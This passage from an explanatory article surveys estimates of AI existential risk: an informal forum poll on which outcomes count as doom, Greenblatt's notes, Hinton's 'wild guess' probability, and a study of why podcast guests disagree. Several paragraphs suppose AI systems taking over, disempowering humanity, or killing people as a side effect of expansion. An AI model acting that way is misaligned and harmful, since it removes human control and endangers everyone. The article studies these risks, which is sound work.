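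The closest thing to a breakdown is *quick polls on agi doom*, an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025. Readers chose the mildest scenario that they would still call doom. The options included a thousand people living in a space station forever, survivors waiting in a bunker while the machines' expansion overheats the Earth, and a bloodless takeover after which human welfare rises. About 80 percent of the 21 people who answered did not count disempowerment as doom. The median estimate was 15 percent both for a catastrophe with mass deaths, which twelve people estimated, and for disempowerment without mass deaths. A dozen readers of one forum can't tell us what experts believe, but the poll shows that a survey can ask about these outcomes separately.

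Greenblatt comes closest to estimating how likely loss of interest is. In his notes, he allows for machines that don't want to expand quickly, but he doesn't give that possibility a separate number. He thinks it makes little difference, because other machines might expand anyway, and even a machine that doesn't want to expand quickly might kill people as a side effect of something else.

### Why these numbers are guesses

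Nobody can calculate the chance of each outcome the way insurers estimate the chance of a house fire, because there are no records of civilisations that built superintelligence. Hinton has said that anyone who gives a probability like his is "really just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, complained that Hinton's figure wasn't based on science or research. Hinton replied, in the interview that 凤凰网 covered, that he wasn't predicting anything. He compared the number to a warning that a car has a 10 percent chance of overturning, enough to keep you from getting in.

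We also won't learn much about who was right by waiting, because extinction would leave nobody to check and survival would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 1 percent and another puts it at 10 percent. Survival is then 99 percent likely on the first estimate and 90 percent likely on the second, which makes it only 1.1 times as likely on the first.

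*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. It then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find where each pair first diverged. About 40 percent of these disagreements were about causes, such as whether one thing would lead to another, and 26 percent were about forecasts. Another 19 percent were about present facts, and only 11 percent were about values.

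LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both think extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, and thinks good AIs can contain bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that self-modifying systems can't be kept safe forever and that humanity might not recover from a single failure.

Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and language models did most of the sorting, although two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. In an earlier project, experts with opposing views spent months discussing AI risk. They too disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts rather than morals, and their estimates hardly moved closer together.
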